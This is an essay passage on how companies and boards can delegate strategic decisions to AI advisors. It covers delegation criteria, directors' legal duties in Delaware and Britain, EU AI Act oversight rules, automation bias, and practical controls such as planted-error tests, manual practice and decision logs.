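In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, Csaszar and colleagues list four conditions that govern how much discretion a company can reasonably hand to an AI system. They are whether the company can score the system's decisions credibly and repeatedly, contain or reverse errors, define a good result in a way that is hard to game, and hold someone responsible. The table applies these conditions to the pump company.

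| Condition | Pricing spare parts | Dividing the investment budget among projects | Buying the competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorable results | Yes, within days and thousands of times a year | Partly, since costs show up in months but returns take years | Barely, with one purchase a decade and many possible causes |
| Reversible errors | Yes | Partly, if the company releases money in stages | Hardly at all after the factories merge |
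| An aim that is hard to game | Mostly | No, if the aim is a single ratio | No, because owners, workers and managers want different things |
| Someone answerable | The pricing manager | The finance director | The board |
| Reasonable role for the AI | Acts within a 5% band | Ranks proposals for people to approve | Analyzes, while people decide |

In capital budgeting, a badly chosen aim can lead an AI system to pick the less profitable project. Suppose a company can fund only one of two projects. One costs $1 million and pays back $1.5 million a year later, and the other costs $10 million and pays back $13 million. A system told to maximize percentage return picks the small project (50% against 30%), and the company earns $0.5 million instead of $3 million. Managers would also learn to trim their proposals to raise the percentage. Csaszar and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that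 a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

The stock market's reaction to an acquisition can provide some faster feedback, within days. The same essay describes research by Kumar and colleagues in which machine-learning models trained on many past deals predicted that reaction better than human decision makers did. But the reaction reflects what investors think of a deal, so a system optimized for it might favor purchases that sound good in a press release.

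Sometimes a company can change the decision to better fit the conditions. The pump company might buy 20% of its competitor with an option on the rest, and see two years of accounts before committing the full $400 million. Hill suggests that in unfamiliar areas a company can allow experiments while limiting commitments it can't undo. Hill also warns that permission for a narrow use can grow into authority for a broader one without anyone noticing, as when people start to treat a summarizing tool as an independent check. An expiry date on each permission would at least make someone review it.

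The four conditions don't account for people outside the company. Decisions about daily apartment rents meet them about as well as decisions about spare parts do, yet the harm alleged in the RealPage case fell on renters. A company that delegates a decision because it can absorb the errors itself may not have considered who else they could harm.

### Directors' duties in Delaware and Britain

Company law limits what a board can delegate. Delaware is the legal home of about two thirds of the largest American companies. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a board must manage the corporation or direct the people who do, so directors can delegate daily business to executives. Every director must be a natural person, so a Delaware corporation couldn't give software a board seat like the one SKAI holds in Kazakhstan. At companies formed since July 1996, the board can't delegate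 approval of a merger to a committee of directors if the law requires a shareholder vote on the merger.

Directors have strong protection when they rely in good faith on company records or on information from officers, employees and board committees. The same protection covers advice from anyone else the company selected with reasonable care, on matters the director reasonably believes are within that person's expertise. A commentary on the legal site Mondaq argues that an AI system is not a "person" in this sense, so a board has to rely on the people who use and validate the system. On that reading, the pump company's directors are safer if the finance director has checked the AI-written valuation and presents it as his own report than if they get it straight from the software.

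Lawyers broadly agree that a careful board should check the AI it relies on. The law firm Goodwin (2026) argues that AI can help directors fulfill their duties of care and oversight but can't fulfill those duties for them, and that untested output is no substitute for the board's own judgment. According to a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), directors don't have to understand the internal workings of AI that monitors a company's risks, but they must make a good-faith effort to validate and supervise it.

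The consequences for a board that does none of this are less clear. Delaware courts normally won't second-guess an informed decision that directors made in good faith, even if it turned out badly. Montagnani and Passador (2026) point out that courts defer on the assumption that people exercised the judgment, which is no longer obvious when an algorithm in effect determines the outcome. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that a board failed to oversee AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

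The legal standard for how carefully directors must prepare is probably low. In the 1985 case *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, Delaware's supreme court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting with a 20-minute oral presentation and no written valuation. A board with a sixty-page AI analysis would look far better prepared, even if its directors understood less. In 1986, Delaware changed its law to let companies shield directors from damages for carelessness, and most large companies do. A director who skims an AI report and votes yes therefore runs little risk of having to pay damages if the decision turns out badly.

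British law puts more weight on the director's own thinking. The Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment and to show the care and skill that anyone in their role should have, or more if they have special expertise. Directors can take advice under this duty, but they can't just sign whatever an advisor proposes. The Act lacks Delaware's protection for directors who rely on advice, though a court may excuse a director who acted honestly and reasonably.

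The most relevant British case followed the 1995 collapse of Barings, a bank ruined by the hidden losses of one trader, Nick Leeson. The High Court held in 1999 that directors may delegate and may, within reason, trust the people they delegate to, but must still supervise them and keep a sufficient understanding of the business. This requirement comes close to a legal duty to avoid deskilling, so a board that can no longer follow how its company values an acquisition may be in breach even if the valuation is right.

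### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias, but only in its rules for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, reproduced on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

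These rules mostly don't cover corporate strategy. The legal website datenrecht.ch lists the eight high-risk areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The rules separately cover AI in certain regulated products. A system that advises the pump company on buying a competitor fits none of these categories.

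A strategy tool could still fall under the Act if it evaluates individual employees. The Act probably covers scoring a factory's workers on past performance to choose who keeps a job, but probably not estimating how much the merged company would save by closing the factory.

A system can still be high-risk when a human formally makes the decision. The European Commission's *Employment* page classifies a tool that ranks job applicants as high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its rankings are a primary input to their decisions. A tool that suggests busy areas to food couriers is not high-risk. Couriers can ignore it without penalty, and the company keeps no record of who does. In these examples, the Commission looks at how much the output shapes decisions in practice, which also determines whether a person's right to decide is real or only formal.

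None of these oversight rules applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now take effect on December 2, 2027 for the eight areas and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*.

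Even where the Act applies, it may not change behavior much. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A provider can warn directors that they might rely on its system too much, but it can't shorten their agenda or give them more time to read the papers. In the flight simulator, explaining the bias to people only partly helped.

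### When human review gives false comfort

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks rules like these can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to do the checking expected of them, and that the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look legitimate. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who reviews the output, and a supplier can say the decision was the agency's. RealPage made a similar defense when it said its customers always had full discretion.

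Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would have a say before the agency adopted the algorithm. A board could likewise require its managers to show that reviewers catch errors before it counts review as a safeguard.

One reply is that human approval has purposes besides catching mistakes. In a 2023 article on oversight, Laux distinguishes people who correct an AI system's decisions from people who take part in making them. Directors voting on a board are taking part. Because they vote, shareholders have people they can question and, in most Delaware corporations, remove without giving a reason. Another reply is that oversight varies in quality. In the puzzle experiments, payment and feedback roughly doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected. People still accepted most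 wrong answers, but the gain is a reason to improve and measure review before giving up on it. Green also asks for evidence, so the disagreement is partly about who should have to produce it.

Having someone to blame can mean blaming a person who had little control over the automated system, as *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver. In these cases, the person takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

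Elish's example from 1979 is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish acknowledges that the operators made serious mistakes. But managers had ignored a recurring fault in the plant's filters, and designers had built a control room that misled the operators.

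Directors don't fit this description well, because they choose the system, set the timetable and can cancel the contract. The likelier crumple zone at the pump company is an analyst who has an hour to check sixty pages and whose initials appear on the cover. Removing blame altogether wouldn't help, since some people check more carefully when they have to answer for the result. Hill suggests matching accountability to influence and control, so that the people who bought the system, maintain its data, approve its use and act on its output each answer for their own part. Anyone who has to sign also needs enough time to check and a real power to refuse.

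### Why the override rate misleads

A company that wants evidence of control may count how often people reject the AI's advice. Green warns that such counts can give false reassurance. Suppose, for example, that an advisor gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and the board overrides ten of its recommendations.

| Recommendations overridden | Right decisions | Correct-rejection rate | Correct-acceptance rate |
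|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 wrong ones | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 at random, on average | 82 | 10% | 90% |
| 10 right ones | 80 | 0% | 89% |
| None | 90 | 0% | 100% |

If the board picks its ten overrides at random, on average one will fix an error and nine will make a right answer wrong, leaving 90 + 1 − 9 = 82 right answers. The first three rows of the table all have a 10% override rate, but their results range from perfect to worse than no review. On yes-or-no questions with equal stakes, overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides are correct.

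Setting a target for overrides would make matters worse. Managers who had to reject one recommendation in ten could meet the quota by rejecting trivial ones at the end of the year. Much better measures are the correct-rejection rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that managers reject, and the correct-acceptance rate, which is the share of right ones they accept. The company should report both, since someone who rejects everything has a perfect correct-rejection rate. To calculate these rates, the company has to know which recommendations were wrong, and for strategic decisions it won't know for years. It can instead use cases where someone already knows the answer.

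### Planted-error tests

Airport security has a similar problem, because X-ray screeners almost never see a real bomb. Many airports use software that inserts pictures of weapons and explosives into the X-ray images of real bags. When a screener flags one, the software immediately shows that it was artificial. It also records the ones the screener missed, so supervisors can calculate a detection rate.

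The planted images may also keep screeners alert. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues later found that newly trained airport screeners also missed more threats when threats were rare. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback reduced later misses. People who review an AI advisor that is nearly always right also rarely see errors, so occasional practice on flawed papers might help them too.

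At the pump company, an internal auditor could take the papers from an old acquisition, change the names and figures, and plant a flaw. The auditor might count one order twice in the valuation, omit from the summary the condition that two customers renew, or remove an option, since people who check figures tend to overlook what is missing. About half the papers should contain no planted flaw, so that the test also measures how often directors correctly accept a paper. Directors would review the papers with their usual time and staff and hear the results immediately afterwards. The auditor should not plant errors in live papers. Baggage software reveals its fakes within seconds, but a board paper circulates for days, and someone might act on the error.

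A perfect score on a short test proves less than it seems to. If reviewers miss a share *m* of flaws, the chance that they catch all *n* planted flaws is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a perfect score only one time in 20:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Planted flaws | Miss rate could be as high as, if reviewers catch all | Miss rate could be as high as, if they miss one |
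|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |

Small tests are better at exposing weak review than at certifying good review. A board that misses half of all flaws has only about a 1% chance of catching nine or more out of ten, so a test with ten flawed papers would almost certainly reveal the problem. To show that its board misses fewer than one flaw in ten, the pump company would need thirty flawed papers and about as many sound ones. It faces only one large acquisition in a decade, so the papers would all have to come from past or simulated cases. At an hour each, they would take about sixty hours of every director's time. It would be more realistic to give the long test to the few employees who check valuations for the board, and give the directors ten short papers spread over a year.

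The result applies only to the kinds of flaw that the auditor thought of. If the auditor, the directors and the AI system all share a mistaken belief about the industry, nobody will think to plant it as a flaw. People who know they are being tested may also read more carefully than usual. The supporting experiments had people look at pictures, so it is unclear how much the practice would improve a board's reading of a valuation.

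### Practice without the system

Checking a valuation also requires people who could produce one. Airlines have dealt with this problem longest. Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, left to fly by hand, stalled an aircraft they could have kept flying.

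In January 2013 the American aviation regulator advised airlines to have pilots fly manually more often when conditions allow. It warned that continuous use of automated systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover quickly when something goes wrong. The advice drew on flight data showing more errors in manual handling, not on a test of whether practice fixes them.

A 2014 experiment by Stephen Casner and colleagues suggests that thinking skills need the most practice. They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually took the automation away. The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and recognizing that an instrument had failed. Pilots who had stayed mentally engaged while the automation flew seemed to keep those skills better.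 The sample was small, and the link with engagement is a correlation. Still, strategic work consists almost entirely of thinking tasks, so the result gives companies some reason to practice them.

The pump company could run its exercises on small real decisions. Every quarter, two employees would value a minor supplier from the original accounts with the AI system switched off, then compare their figure with the system's. At least one should be a junior employee who has never done this alone. The two should also decide what to investigate, because if they practiced only the arithmetic, they would depend on the system to frame the problem. The company would then have a record of how many employees can still do the job. Studies of colonoscopy disagree on how fast unaided skill fades, so the quarterly interval is a guess, and the company could lengthen it if the results stay good.

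### Plausible controls with little direct evidence

At least some measurements from other fields support planted errors and manual practice, while the case for decision logs, rehearsed withdrawals and independence from the supplier rests mainly on reasoning.

A decision log records what people thought before they knew the outcome. For the acquisition, it would hold each director's private estimate, the AI system's version, its recommendation and the conditions attached, and the reasons for accepting or rejecting that recommendation. The EU AI Act will require a similar record for high-risk systems once its postponed rules apply. Organizations that use such systems will have to keep the logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A board that waits four years to learn whether a purchase worked would have to keep its decision log much longer.

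The most useful entries are forecasts that come due soon. For example, the board can check "The largest customer will renew by March, 70% likely" within months. One forecast can't show whether the forecaster is overconfident, but if the log holds forty at 70%, about 28 should come true, and fewer than 20 would be strong evidence of overconfidence. Hill also recommends near-term checks on assumptions when the final outcome is far off, and cautions that a well-documented approval can rest on poor evidence. Directors may write defensively, because shareholders who sue can often obtain board records.

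A company needs to rehearse withdrawal because stopping a system is easier than working without it. A stop button of the kind Article 14 requires halts the software, but the company still has to value the next target. In a rehearsal, the pump company would turn its advisor off for a month and note how long each analysis took, which data nobody could find and which questions nobody could answer. If a valuation took three weeks instead of two days, the board would know roughly how much time it would lose by refusing the system during a bidding contest. The company should also write down in advance what would make it withdraw the system for good, such as two serious errors in a year that were found only by chance. Hill notes that a policy gives little effective control if it can't interrupt the workflow.

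Financial firms in the European Union already have to do something similar. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required them to have and test exit plans for outside technology services that support important functions. The law mainly addresses outages and failing suppliers. A rehearsal that only restored the data could succeed technically but would miss most of the problem, which is whether staff can still make the judgments themselves.

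Contracts can help keep a company independent of its AI supplier. The company needs its own copies of the data, its questions and the answers, in a form another system can read. It also needs notice before the supplier changes the model. Whoever tests the system should not work for the supplier, and the supplier's staff should have no say in whether an employee can reject a recommendation. RealPage's advisors allegedly had such a say. A contract with a second supplier protects against price rises and outages, but less well against errors, because models from different companies often make the same errors.

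Each time the supplier replaces the model, the company can run the same thirty old valuations through the new version. If the average comes out 12% higher on the same facts, the board can find out before the next purchase that its advisor differs from the one it approved.
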